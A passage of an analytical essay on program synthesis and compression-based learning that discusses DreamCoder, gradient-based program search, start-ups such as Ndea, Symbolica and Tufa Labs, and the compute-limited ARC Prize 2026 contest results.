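1. **Solving.** The system searches for programs that solve a set of training tasks, with a neural network as the guide.
2. **Compressing.** It rewrites the solutions in equivalent forms, looks for pieces that recur, and adds a piece to the library if this shortens the library and the solutions taken together.
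3. **Dreaming.** It assembles random programs from the enlarged library, turns them into practice tasks, and trains the network on these and on the tasks it has already solved.

Compression makes the solutions shorter, and dreaming reduces the number of plausible choices at each step. The library adds primitives to choose from, but the shorter solutions usually make the search smaller overall. For example, four steps with 150 primitives give about 5 × 10⁸ candidates, compared with 2.4 × 10²⁰ for twelve steps with 50.

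Ellis and colleagues demonstrate the effect with the task of sorting a list of numbers. DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then to find its maximum, then to find its *n*th largest element. With that last operation in its library, it found a sorting program of five function calls in under ten minutes. The same program written in the original primitives has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it. On 108 text-editing problems, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards, with ten minutes allowed per problem.

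Training usually took about a day on 20 to 100 ordinary processors, which a small lab could afford. This is good evidence for the sufficiency claim within a narrow domain. But the tasks within each domain were similar, and the system learned a separate library for each domain. A general system would have to find pieces that remain useful across problems that have little in common.

### Searching with gradients

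Two papers address the lack of a derivative in program search by representing programs in a form that gradient descent can adjust. They are the closest thing to published research from Ndea, because their co-author Clément Bonnet lists the lab as his affiliation, but neither is presented as a report on Ndea's own system.

*Searching Latent Program Spaces* (Macfarlane and Bonnet, 2024) represents a program as a list of 256 numbers, a point in a latent space. One network, the encoder, converts each demonstration into a point, and the system averages these points to get a first guess. A second network, the decoder, takes the guess and an input grid and predicts the output grid. The system then adjusts the 256 numbers by gradient ascent until the decoder reproduces the demonstrations as well as possible, and applies the decoder to the test input.

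Macfarlane and Bonnet trained the networks for two days on puzzles generated from the ARC-AGI-1 training set. On the evaluation puzzles, which are harder and considerably different, search raised the score from 7.75% to 15.5%. Nearly all of the gain came from the first hundredfold increase in run-time compute, and a further hundredfold increase added almost nothing. Adjusting an ordinary network's weights for each puzzle did equally well at the higher compute levels, scoring 16% at best. The programs found by the search are lists of 256 numbers, which have none of the readability or exactness of symbolic programs.

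A learned latent space may also be no easier to search than code. *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (2024) compares the two on programs that control a simulated robot called Karel. Simple hill-climbing, which repeatedly makes small improvements to the code, did significantly better than the leading latent-space methods and was less likely to get stuck.

*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) moves back towards code. Its programs are sequences of instructions, which a neural interpreter carries out one at a time. The system invents the vocabulary of instructions during training. To keep the program differentiable, it treats each instruction as a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary and gradually sharpens the blend until one instruction dominates.

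In one experiment the system learned to shift a sequence left by one to five places, and the test asked for shifts of six to ten. It had invented instruction 231 for a shift of one place and instruction 476 for a shift of two. For a shift of eight, it used the first four times and the second twice. The scores on unfamiliar tasks were much higher than those of the other methods:

| Test on unfamiliar tasks | New system with gradient search | New system without search | Best rival method |
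|---|---|---|---|
| Longer shifts than in training | 99% | 0% | 3% |
| Shorter shifts than in training | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Combinations of operations learned separately | 91% | 17% | 29% |

When Macfarlane and colleagues removed either the discrete instructions or the step-by-step execution, accuracy on unfamiliar tasks fell from 97% to 5% or less. Of these results, this is the clearest evidence for program-like structure, because every method trained on the same tasks and solved nearly all the familiar ones.

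The scale is tiny, though. The sequences have 20 elements, and the language has no conditional branches and no instructions with adjustable arguments, such as "add *k*". Training used 100,000 batches of 512 tasks, or about 51 million tasks, presumably variations on the same few shifts. The system extrapolates very well, but it learns inefficiently. Macfarlane and colleagues thank Chollet for early conversations about handling programs longer than those in training, so the work may reflect Ndea's thinking even if symbolic descent is a different method.

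### Language models as guides

LLMs can guide the search, and somebody else has already trained them. In the systems Ferré describes, much as in Frieder's contest entry, an LLM writes thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle and revises the most promising ones. Revision uses information about a program's errors that plain enumeration discards. If a program puts every object one row too low, for example, an LLM can often work out which line to change.

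In terms of the earlier calculation, a program is short under an LLM if people often write code like it. A path-finding routine may take hundreds of bits in a small grid language but far fewer under a model trained on thousands of such routines. This measure of length guides search very well when the idea needed is familiar, but perhaps poorly when it is new. The reduction in search also depends on the compute already used in an enormous training run.

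*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies Levin tree search to an LLM's reasoning steps, with a limit on the number of calls to the model. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) suggests that a written chain of reasoning can count as a program in natural language. If so, every reasoning model already does program synthesis, and the term no longer distinguishes Ndea from the large labs. But a computer can run a Python program on all the demonstrations and check the results exactly, which it can't do with a paragraph of English.

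### Objections and replies

**The choice of primitives can contain the insight.** Suppose the 100-bit program in the grid example calls a primitive that takes 5,000 bits to define. The total is then 5,100 bits, five times the length of the data. If 400 puzzles share that definition, it adds only 12.5 bits to each, and the program does compress the data. A fair test therefore applies one library of primitives, chosen before anyone sees the puzzles, to many different problems.

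Even then the result depends on the language. The shortest programs for the same data in two general-purpose languages differ in length by at most a constant, however long the data, but Grünwald warns that this is little help with small samples. A 2,000-bit constant would matter a great deal for a 1,000-bit puzzle. The same problem affects Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, which considers every program that fits the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) says the arbitrary choice of language is widely seen as a main challenge for the theory. It also attributes the theory's success to covering every computable possibility, and expresses doubt that simplicity explains it.

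Program-synthesis researchers reply that a system can learn its own primitives. Ellis and colleagues started DreamCoder with a minimal set of operations from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp. It rebuilt the standard tools of functional programming while solving 20 introductory exercises, which took about a year of total processor time. The researchers concluded that learning everything from scratch is probably not the best route to AI, and that designers should supply broad knowledge of the sort children start with.

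Designing primitives by hand is sensible engineering, but it is open to the objection in computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which exploit growing compute eventually beat hand-built knowledge. Learning the primitives is a better answer to that objection, although so far learned primitives have come from small, uniform domains.

**Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can always find the shortest program.** This is because a short candidate may run for a very long time, and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever stop. Grünwald proposes using a restricted language in which one can always compute the shortest description, and accepting that some regularities will be missed. One can also stop each candidate after a fixed time.

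These replies are adequate for most purposes, because the argument from compression doesn't need the shortest possible program. A 110-bit program for 1,000 bits of data is nearly as good as a 100-bit one. The exponential amount of computation that search requires is a far more serious obstacle than uncomputability.

**Perceptual and noisy data are hard to capture in short programs.** A colour photograph of a million pixels takes 24 million bits uncompressed. Most of these describe texture, lighting and camera noise, and only a few bits are needed to say that it shows a cat. A learner that tries to shorten the whole description will therefore spend nearly all its effort on those details. Li and colleagues found a milder version of this problem on ARC, where writing programs worked better for precise calculations, while having a network predict the answer directly worked better for fuzzier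 visual concepts.

Noise alone is manageable, because the second term of the MDL formula measures the information needed to correct a program's errors, so the program need not fit the data exactly. DreamCoder recovered formulas for curves by combining symbolic search with gradient descent on the formulas' numerical constants. Case and Danger recovered differential equations from sparse and noisy measurements without a neural network.

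For perception, the usual reply is a hybrid in which a neural network turns the image into objects and a program reasons about them. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that much real-world data is far messier than their tasks, and recommend relying more on probabilistic and neural methods. This is probably right, but it means using deep learning for part of the job, along with some of the compute it requires.

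**Neural networks may learn compressed rules too.** *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) makes this objection in its title. A large network's billions of weights don't rule this out, even though a short program has only a few hundred bits, because one doesn't have to transmit the weights.

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the untrained network, the training software and a set of unlabelled pictures, and the sender wants to transmit the labels. The sender encodes each new batch of labels using a network trained on the earlier batches. The better the network predicts the labels, the fewer bits they take. The receiver decodes them, repeats the training, and ends up with the same network. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, take the total number of bits sent and subtract the number that the fully trained network would have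 needed. The remainder measures how much information the network had to absorb, regardless of how many weights it has.

They prove that, when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the expected remainder is an upper limit on the description length of what it has learned. On two standard sets of small photographs, the remainder also had correlations above 0.9 with the networks' generalisation error. The argument that short programs should generalise can therefore apply to large networks too. However, the test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs, so this is weaker evidence about unfamiliar problems.

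Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, provide evidence on unfamiliar puzzles. They describe each puzzle with a fixed program template that contains a neural network and some random numbers, and estimate how many bits are needed to specify the numbers that reproduce the known grids. Gradient descent can reduce this estimate, but it can't shorten symbolic code. Their network has only 76,000 weights and is trained only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes each on one consumer graphics card. A conventional network trained on the same puzzles, one at a time, solved 0.75%.

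Much of the difference may come from the design of the network, which Liao and Gu built by hand to treat rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of a puzzle alike. Still, their experiment is a direct and fairly successful test of MDL on Chollet's puzzles. It supports the idea that compression helps a system generalise from very little data, and because the learner is a neural network, it weakens the case that the compressed model must be symbolic.

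The best reply is the experiment with shifted sequences. Conventional networks learned the familiar tasks perfectly and failed on longer ones, so whatever rules they had learned did not extrapolate. But those networks were small and were trained only on shifts, whereas GPT-6 Astra wrote compact logical rules for games that were new to it. The reply is therefore much stronger against small specialised networks than against the largest general-purpose models.

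## Other ventures that rely on program search

Confluence Labs shares Ndea's view of the problem but builds on the language models that Ndea wants to do without. Its launch statement calls learning efficiency "the key bottleneck to solving the world's hardest problems", and its first release, a solver for ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, uses frontier LLMs to write its programs. Y Combinator's *Confluence Labs* lists two founders, Brent Burdick (23) and Niranjan Baskaran (21), both college dropouts, who started the company in San Francisco in 2025. It was in the same Winter 2026 batch as Ndea, and the listing gives no funding figure.

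The solver asks an LLM to write code that turns each example input into its output, and has it build on its earlier attempts. The founders also try to make each problem resemble the LLM's training data and give the model a precise way to measure success. Making problems resemble the training data only works if somebody has already trained the model on a great deal of data. In Chollet's formula, the solver needs little experience of each puzzle because its priors are enormous.

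The founders' position makes sense if "bottleneck" refers to data about the new problem. A drug designer may have results from only fifty experiments, and reading more of the web won't provide the result of the next one. Confluence wants to help by choosing experiments that reveal as much as possible. The nine-cell puzzle shows how programs could be useful here. After example 1, the rule could be either a mirror image or a half turn, each followed by recolouring. If the solver could ask for one more output, it could settle the matter by choosing a lopsided shape, because a shape that looks the same upside down would give the same output under both rules.

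Suppose eight hypotheses are equally likely. An experiment for which four predict one result and four predict another yields one bit of information, and three experiments that each halve the remaining hypotheses identify the right one. An experiment that tests a single hypothesis yields only 0.54 bits on average, and it may take seven of these to find the right one. Hypotheses written as programs suit this planning because a computer can run all of them on a proposed experiment and compare their predictions.

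Success is harder to measure outside puzzles. A computer can check a program against a few coloured grids with very little computation, but testing a drug candidate takes laboratory work. Confluence's method should therefore transfer best to problems where existing data can rule out most bad programs. At launch the company was looking for partners in hardware engineering, biology and materials science, and it reported no results in those fields.

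These ventures can be sorted into three groups by how they use deep learning. Some want to replace it as the foundation of AI, some train small models of their own to guide a search, and the rest, including Confluence, have other companies' language models write and test the programs. The groups are not fixed, since Symbolica and Tufa Labs have both moved towards using models built by others.

| Company | Founded | Known funding | Initial approach | Approach in 2026 | Intended use |
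|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ndea | 2024 | About $43 million, unconfirmed | Replace or complement deep learning | Symbolic models, with neural search guidance | Scientific research |
| Symbolica | 2022 | Over $30 million | Replace current deep learning methods | Research on a replacement, plus a product that runs on existing LLMs | General reasoning, AI agents |
| Tufa Labs | 2024 | Founder's work in finance | For games, small networks trained from scratch | An open LLM that writes Python | Basic research |
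| Confluence Labs | 2025 | None announced at launch | LLMs write programs | Same | Science and engineering with little data |
| Poetiq | 2025 | $45.8 million | Software that builds LLM agents | Same | Business problems |
| Impossible Research | Unclear | Unclear | LLMs write simulators | Same | Discovering how environments work |

### Replacing deep learning

Symbolica is the closest to Ndea in ambition. Its *Neural + Symbolic* describes the company's goal as a fully general program-synthesis engine built on its own non-LLM architecture. The company chose program synthesis and theorem proving because it thinks a good enough system for either could handle many other problems that involve searching through combinations.

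Its main tools are category theory, the mathematics of how structures map to one another and how those maps combine, and type theory, which governs what kinds of data an operation can accept and return. Types can make a search much smaller. If only twenty of a hundred primitives accept the kind of data available at each step, the number of five-step programs falls from ten billion to 20⁵, or 3.2 million, and the search can discard the rest without running them. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from Symbolica's system. Types can't distinguish `mirror_lr` from `half_turn`, since both take a grid and return a grid, so the system still needs another way to choose between them.

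Symbolica also aims to generate provably correct programs. This is valuable when someone has specified exactly what the program must do. A few examples are not a complete specification, so a program can be proven to reproduce them and still follow the wrong rule.

Symbolica has changed direction more than once. The mathematician John Baez calls it a "cautionary tale" in his survey *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025). Its founder, George Morgan, was an engineer at Tesla who doubted that current deep learning could scale to solve every problem. According to two of its research leads, Lessard and Gavranović, the company began with $2 million and a plan to make learning more efficient by rewriting hypergraphs, networks in which one link can join more than two points. The plan proved unviable, and within about two years the company turned to categorical deep learning, the subject of Gavranović's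 doctoral thesis.

Symbolica then wrote a paper on categorical deep learning with Google DeepMind. VentureBeat's *Move over, deep learning* presents it as an advance on geometric deep learning, the design of networks with built-in symmetries, such as Liao and Gu's puzzle solver. Symmetries are operations that can be undone, such as rotations, but programs also need operations that can't be, such as adding up a list of numbers. A theory that covers both kinds of operation could help engineers design networks that calculate more reliably, but it doesn't show that such networks would take little compute to train.

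Symbolica says in a job advertisement that it has raised over $30 million in total from Khosla Ventures, General Catalyst and others. Its *Intelligence, Redefined* lists offices in San Francisco and London and promotes a product called Agentica, whose beta version Symbolica announced in March 2026. Users describe a task in plain English and connect their tools, and Agentica's agents write and run code to solve it.

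Agentica can run with any model, so it doesn't need Symbolica's own architecture. *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (Symbolica, 2026) reports a score of 36% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, which Agentica achieved using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Symbolica presents Agentica as a first step towards its engine, and acknowledges that it hasn't solved general program synthesis and may not succeed. Selling agents is a reasonable way to pay for long-term research, but Agentica's sales and scores can't show that the company has found a substitute for LLMs, because an LLM still writes the code.

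A low-budget general learner from Symbolica or Ndea would prove the sufficiency claim only if it did not depend on a large model somewhere else. Symbolica has not built such a learner in four years. Its record is weak evidence of whether Ndea's very different method will work, but it shows that a lab can set out to replace current methods and end up selling a product that depends on them.

### Training small models to guide the search

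Compute is easiest to count for a company that trains its own network to guide the search. The total should include the compute used to train the network, run the search, and produce the training data. If a frontier LLM wrote the practice puzzles, some of the LLM's compute counts toward the total, even though the small network contains none of the LLM's weights. A strong result with a small total would directly support the sufficiency claim.

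Much of the published work in this area, including DreamCoder, comes from academic researchers. Ndea's search-guidance team makes it the clearest commercial example, even though its longer-term aim is to replace deep learning. ARC Prize defines program search more broadly, to include training a tiny network on a single task, with the network's weights as the program. Liao and Gu's solver would qualify under this definition, but the definition is so broad that it also includes learning by gradient descent, the method Ndea wants to replace.

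Tufa Labs, a research group in Zurich, offers some evidence of why a small lab might stop training from scratch. In a hiring post on Hacker News (July 2025), its founder said he had moved into AI research from quantitative finance and had used his finance work to fund the lab about a year earlier. The group started with ARC, then turned to LLM-based reasoning after the release of o3. Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026) names the founder as Benjamin Crouzier and interviews him with four colleagues.

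One of them, Dries Smit, won an early ARC-AGI-3 contest without using an LLM. His system trained a small network during play to predict which actions would change the picture. These predictions guided an otherwise brute-force search. The system searched for moves rather than programs, but it relied on learned guidance in much the same way. The approach stopped working well after the organisers made the games harder and began to penalise wasted actions.

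The team also tried training a network by reinforcement learning on many games, but found it far easier to start from an LLM. In a separate experiment, Smit generated variations on a simple game in which the player had to work out what the objects were and place them in the right order. A vision model learned to do this without language, but it needed about 10,000 variations of that one set-up, and Smit expected the real games to require more. The result is informal and comes from an interview with Smit, so the number is a rough guide at best. It does show that a network can learn such skills from scratch, and why a small team with a deadline would rather use a model already trained on information about mazes and keys.

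Some of the LLM's advantage comes from knowing how people design games. The Tufa team found that rotating the games or changing their colours made them significantly harder for both people and its own system, although the rules stayed the same. Familiar conventions, such as bright objects on a dull background, evidently help. Knowing these conventions may be of little use for predicting how a new material behaves, so Tufa's switch to LLMs was sensible for the contest but is weaker evidence that LLMs suit the scientific problems Ndea hopes to solve.

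### Having language models write the programs

Tufa's 2026 system uses an open Qwen model that plays each game by writing and running Python. According to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-made tools worsened the model's performance, and credited its progress to better base models and the ability to process images. In the interview, one member said the lab subscribes to the bitter lesson, but another, Jeroen Cottaar, was less convinced and expected careful design to win the 2026 contest. Faisal reports that Tufa won the ARC-AGI-3 contest. The win seems a poor example of ideas beating compute, since the team gives so much credit to the underlying model.

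Poetiq has the most confirmed funding of these companies. Shumeet Baluja and Ian Fischer, both formerly of Google DeepMind, launched it in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). FYRFLY Venture Partners and Surface Ventures led its $45.8 million seed round, and Y Combinator also invested, as Goulart (2026) reports in *AI Meta-System Developer Poetiq Raises $45.8M*. Baluja describes LLMs as "impressive databases" but "not the best tools for deep reasoning".

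Poetiq's software uses examples of a task to build a specialised agent around an LLM, then keeps refining the agent. It also tries to save money by ending a query once the LLM has enough information to answer. Poetiq searches for a good procedure for using a model, so it fits this group only if the agent counts as a program. Baluja calls the process recursive self-improvement, but it improves only the software around the LLM. The LLM itself belongs to another company and does not change.

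Poetiq's customers provide a few hundred examples instead of thousands or millions. Needing so few could be very useful to a business, but it is still roughly a hundred times as many as an ARC puzzle provides. Poetiq's results on ARC are therefore not a reason to expect its commercial agents to learn from two or three examples.

In a January 2026 press release, Poetiq claimed to be on "the fastest path to AGI". It also described replacing Google's Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.2 as soon as OpenAI released it, then setting a new record on ARC-AGI-2. This is a strong business position, because a rival's spending on training also improves Poetiq's product. But if Poetiq reached AGI this way, it would have relied partly on large-scale training.

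Impossible Research has LLMs write simulators. Its system, Schema, turns the picture on the screen into objects and relations it can track. An LLM then writes a program that predicts how each action will change them. Schema checks the program against the moves it has already made, revises it when a prediction fails, and tests plans in the simulator before acting in the real game. Planning in a simulator suits ARC-AGI-3 because only real actions count against the score.

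Schema's near-perfect score on the public games started a long argument on Hacker News. Some commenters compared letting a model play against its own copy of the game to using a calculator in an algebra exam. Others replied that the hard part of the test was working out the rules well enough to write the copy, within a limited number of actions. The second view is more convincing, since people also imagine the result of a move before making it. The critics have a stronger point about scope, because the games' rules are simple enough for a program to reproduce exactly. Impossible Research says it wants to extend the method to much richer environments, where an exact copy may not be possible.

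In terms of effective compute, *A* × *C*, these companies work on *A* while others pay for most of *C*. Their success would support the sufficiency claim only if the same method worked almost as well with a model trained with far less compute. Commercial success alone would be very little evidence of this, because customers pay for a working product and have no reason to care who trained the model inside it.

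The companies may also struggle to keep their advantage. One commenter in the Schema discussion expected future models to build their own harnesses for each problem, and GPT-6 Astra's habit of writing down the rules of unfamiliar games is a step in that direction. If large labs can train their models to do these things, they will get much of the benefit of the small companies' ideas.

The choices made by Symbolica and Tufa are good evidence about what is practical in 2026, but much weaker evidence that replacing or avoiding LLMs can't work. Start-ups need revenue and contests have deadlines, and renting or downloading a model is much quicker than inventing an alternative. Small companies would probably turn to LLMs even if a better route existed but took ten years to find.

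### Bets on other missing ideas

Several better-funded companies also think that AI needs a new idea, but don't expect it to come mainly from program search. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs is developing world models, systems that learn to predict how an environment will change. It plans to publish its research and much of its code, and investors valued it at $3.5 billion before it had a product, according to IO+'s *Europe's 1B AI bet*. Emulate, which former members of Google DeepMind's Genie team founded, is also working on world models. It was in talks in September 2026 to raise up to $700 million, as Dina (2026) reported in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*. Schema's simulators are world models too, but they consist of readable code. Safe Superintelligence, a research lab that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, doesn't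 present itself as a program-synthesis company either. Richard Socher's Recursive Superintelligence comes closer, because it wants AI to run experiments on its own code, but its main bet is on open-ended self-improvement. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*, a page by one of its lead investors, puts its early funding at $650 million, about fifteen times the unconfirmed figure for Ndea. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would rent about 12,000 GPUs for three years, which suggests that the company expects compute to matter, though it may also believe that ideas are scarce.

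## Contests run under a fixed compute limit

Companies have very unequal budgets, which makes it hard to tell whose ideas are better. The ARC Prize contests partly offset this by running every entry on the same hardware for the same number of hours. In 2026 the winners scored 91.25% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 72.56% on the games of ARC-AGI-3, using machines that a student could afford to rent. But the best-documented high-scoring system starts from an open LLM whose training probably took tens of thousands of times as much computation as a contest run.

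### How the contests work

Entrants hand in a program rather than a list of answers. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, runs the program on puzzles the entrants have never seen. The machine has no internet connection, so the program can't pass the puzzles to a commercial model such as GPT or Claude. ARC Prize makes entrants publish their code before they receive official private scores, so other people can check a winning system and build on it the following year.

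*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports that a program entered in the ARC-AGI-2 contest has twelve hours on four L4 GPUs to solve 240 hidden puzzles, or three minutes per puzzle. Scores on half the puzzles, the semi-private set, determine the public leaderboard during the contest, while scores on the rest, the private set, determine the prizes. The program may submit two answers for each test grid. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, only an exact match earns credit. For ARC-AGI-3, the program has nine hours on one larger GPU, an RTX PRO 6000. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* values the compute for grid puzzles at $50 per 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

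The rules don't limit compute used before the run. Entrants may bring any open model, however much compute was used to train it, and may test many versions of their system. Nguyen and Trinh report 189 runs on the semi-private puzzles. If every run took the full twelve hours, a team of two used about 9,000 GPU-hours. They also found that scores from repeated runs of the same system had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. A two-point gap between entries is therefore weak evidence that one is better, and the best score from many runs will overstate how good a system is.

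### From program search to language models

*ARC-AGI-3* recounts that brute-force program search won the 2020 contest with about 20% on ARC-AGI-1. The methods were very different by the 2024 contest, in which the best private score rose from 33% to 55.5%. The ARChitects team scored 53.5% without searching for a program. They trained an LLM to write output grids as text. For each test puzzle, their system briefly trained the LLM again on that puzzle's demonstrations (test-time training) and generated several likely grids. It then chose a grid that the LLM still rated as likely when the puzzle was rotated or reflected.

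Nobody won the $600,000 grand prize that year. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) called this strong evidence that the solution did not yet exist, and concluded that AGI still needed new ideas. The contest moved to the harder ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, and NVARC, a team of two researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA, won with 24.03%. NVIDIA attributes the score to an LLM with only four billion weights, which followed the ARChitects' design and was fine-tuned on 3.26 million practice examples. *ARC Prize 2025* puts the compute cost at 20 cents a puzzle. The ARChitects came second with LLaDA-8B, an open LLM that fills in masked parts of a grid and can then improve its guesses.

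Program search did better in the contest for papers. ARC Prize gave second place in 2025 to SOAR, in which an LLM writes programs, an evolutionary search improves them, and the LLM trains on the record of the search. SOAR solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1 without a hand-made DSL. In the main contests, LLMs that predicted grids directly did better than program search, which would be surprising if explicit programs were what current AI lacked.

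### The 2026 results

Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest, and Tufa Labs came second. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest, and Chen came second. Faisal reports that four teams passed the 85% target on ARC-AGI-2 and that the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed. Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) explains how Chen's system works. It probably uses a pretrained LLM, since no known system without one comes close to its score.

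Frieder gives a much fuller account of a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Those scores are from the public leaderboard, so they can't be ranked against the private scores of Chen and Tufa. The system's LLM agents write programs for the grid puzzles but follow a different routine for the games. In a game, each agent tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, which remain available when the LLM runs out of room for its earlier text. The LLM's weights don't change in response to the test games, so the agent can store what it learns about a game only in its files or the text it is currently reading.

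This is quite close to the symbolic modelling that Ndea has in mind, because a person could read the files and run the scripts. But the LLM has to come up with the rules first.

Much of the work went into fitting the LLM onto the contest machine. Uncompressed, the LLM takes up about 350 gigabytes, but the machine's four L4 cards have only 96 gigabytes in total. The LLM is a mixture of experts, so each layer contains hundreds of small sub-networks but uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). This keeps the computation per token small, but all the experts take up memory. Frieder removed some experts, stored the rest at about three bits per weight, and trained the compressed LLM to imitate the original. Storing the weights at three bits would alone shrink the LLM to 66 gigabytes. A smaller model also speeds up text generation by drafting text for the LLM to check.

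Frieder concludes, as the paper's title says, that there are no silver bullets. The scores came from many choices about design, training and running the model, and no single choice explains them. If the same is true of the other leading entries, they did well by combining many modest improvements to a strong base model. That would fit poorly with the idea that the field needs one big insight, though solving these puzzles is a much smaller problem than general intelligence.

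*Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) uses program search in a more traditional way. An LLM spends up to 60% of the twelve hours writing starting programs. A genetic search then uses the remaining time to vary and recombine programs, keeping the better ones. The split prevents slow LLM conversations from using up the time left for the search.

Tufa's score on the games rose from 1.21% for its June system, The Duck, which won an interim prize, to 72.56% by the end of the contest. ARC Prize describes The Duck as a Qwen model with 27 billion weights that can look at the board as a picture, as a raw grid or as separate regions, and drops its oldest messages so that it can play indefinitely. A system that finished every level with the same efficiency would score 72.56% if it took about 17% more actions than the human reference player. It would score 1.21% if it took nine times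 as many, although in practice such a low score mostly reflects unfinished levels.

Tufa's entry ran for nine hours on one GPU, which would cost about $18 at $2 an hour. ARC Prize reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness, at a cost of $26,000. The two were tested on different hidden games, and Tufa had months to prepare for games of this kind. Still, a thousandfold difference in cost is good evidence that better methods can replace a lot of run-time compute.

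### The same model in different hands

Several entrants built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the LLM that Frieder used. They also ran on the same machine and faced the same hidden tasks, so comparing their scores is close to a controlled test of method.

| Contest | Entry | Public leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Nguyen and Trinh | 56.67% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Frieder | 87.22% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* | 16.53% |
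| ARC-AGI-3 | Frieder | 75.56% |

The gaps of 31 and 59 points are far larger than the variation between runs that Nguyen and Trinh measured for a smaller model. Frieder trained the LLM further, so the training compute was not exactly equal, but the extra training can hardly have added much to the compute used originally. These comparisons are the best evidence from the contests that ideas matter, as long as "ideas" includes careful engineering.

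Predicting which ideas will work is much harder. Banwait argues in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that LLMs play badly because they can't see the board properly. In one informal test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed the first level of a game after 200 to 300 actions when it was given the board as a table of numbers. It finished the level in 12 to 24 actions when given a picture, and in six when it could also write search routines in Python. A person needs about ten. The test ran each version only once, but the difference is very large.

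Banwait therefore wrote a program that lists the objects in each frame and their geometric relations in 35 milliseconds, with no neural network. It reports what it can measure as fact and attaches a quick test to each guess, such as which object the player controls. The idea is sensible and uses almost no compute, but the full system scored only 16.53% on the hidden games. Tufa had already found that hand-made tools made its own model play worse. Better perception clearly helps, but Frieder's much higher score with the same LLM suggests that perception was not the main problem.

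Nguyen and Trinh were similarly disappointed by practice puzzles. They wrote a DSL, used it to generate 12,000 rules with distinct behavior, and made 95,993 puzzles from them. Automatic checks rejected any puzzle that simple shortcuts could solve. Training NVARC's four-billion-weight model further on 1,920 real puzzles, together with better scheduling, raised its average score from 28.96% to 33.06%. None of the versions trained on the synthetic puzzles improved on the one trained on real puzzles alone, possibly because the synthetic puzzles didn't resemble ARC closely enough. The output grid had the same shape as the input in only 10% of the synthetic examples, compared with 70% in the public test puzzles. For program-synthesis labs, this suggests that generating many distinct programs does not necessarily produce useful training data.

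Better use of time helped much more. With a different Qwen model, of 27 billion weights, Nguyen and Trinh raised the score from 26.81% to 44.03%. Most of the gain came from changes in how the system ran, such as starting a long attempt at every grid before making any second attempts, and writing a Python program after each answer to check the rule against the demonstrations. But the ARC Prize Foundation had obtained 42.36% from the unmodified model with no time limit. Much of the team's work therefore went into recovering accuracy lost to the time limit.

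An ordinary open model, with no contest-specific method around it, scored 42.36%. That was 18 points more than the winner of the 2025 contest, although the model ran without the time limit and on a different hidden set. The 2026 entrants got this improvement from the model's developer. Some of it presumably came from better training methods, so entrants who use a pretrained model benefit from other people's ideas as well as their compute.

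### Systems that inherit little or nothing

Case and Danger went to the opposite extreme with AlexNot, their solver without a neural network. It uses evolutionary search to look for programs that compress the examples, and pattern-matchers suggest which changes to try. It keeps a range of plausible programs rather than only the best one. AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33%) for $0.000035 each, more than 5,000 times cheaper than NVARC.

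Case and Danger are too generous in describing 13.33% as on a par with the top three private scores of 2025, because developers can study the public puzzles, but not the private ones, while they write their pattern-matchers. AlexNot is still astonishingly fast for a solver that gets any of these puzzles right. It finishes all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes on the contest machine, so Case and Danger used the remaining hours to run NVARC's solver too.

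The combination scored 31.53% on the public leaderboard, 2.6 points above the 28.96% that the released NVARC model averaged by itself in Nguyen and Trinh's tests. Case and Danger take their score as evidence that neural and symbolic methods work better together than apart. They may be right, but the gain is only slightly more than the standard deviation between identical runs, so it could easily be luck.

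Case and Danger recovered the differential equations with a second version, AlexNot-ODE. Such equations state how fast a quantity changes given its present value, such as the size of a population whose growth slows as it uses up its food. AlexNot-ODE rediscovered equations from physics, the life sciences and business. This is closer to Ndea's scientific aims than any puzzle, and it shows that the method is not restricted to coloured grids. But rediscovery is easier than discovery, because the designers already know what sort of operations the answer will need. Case and Danger offer AlexNot as a proof of concept for adding more symbolic reasoning to neural systems, and don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

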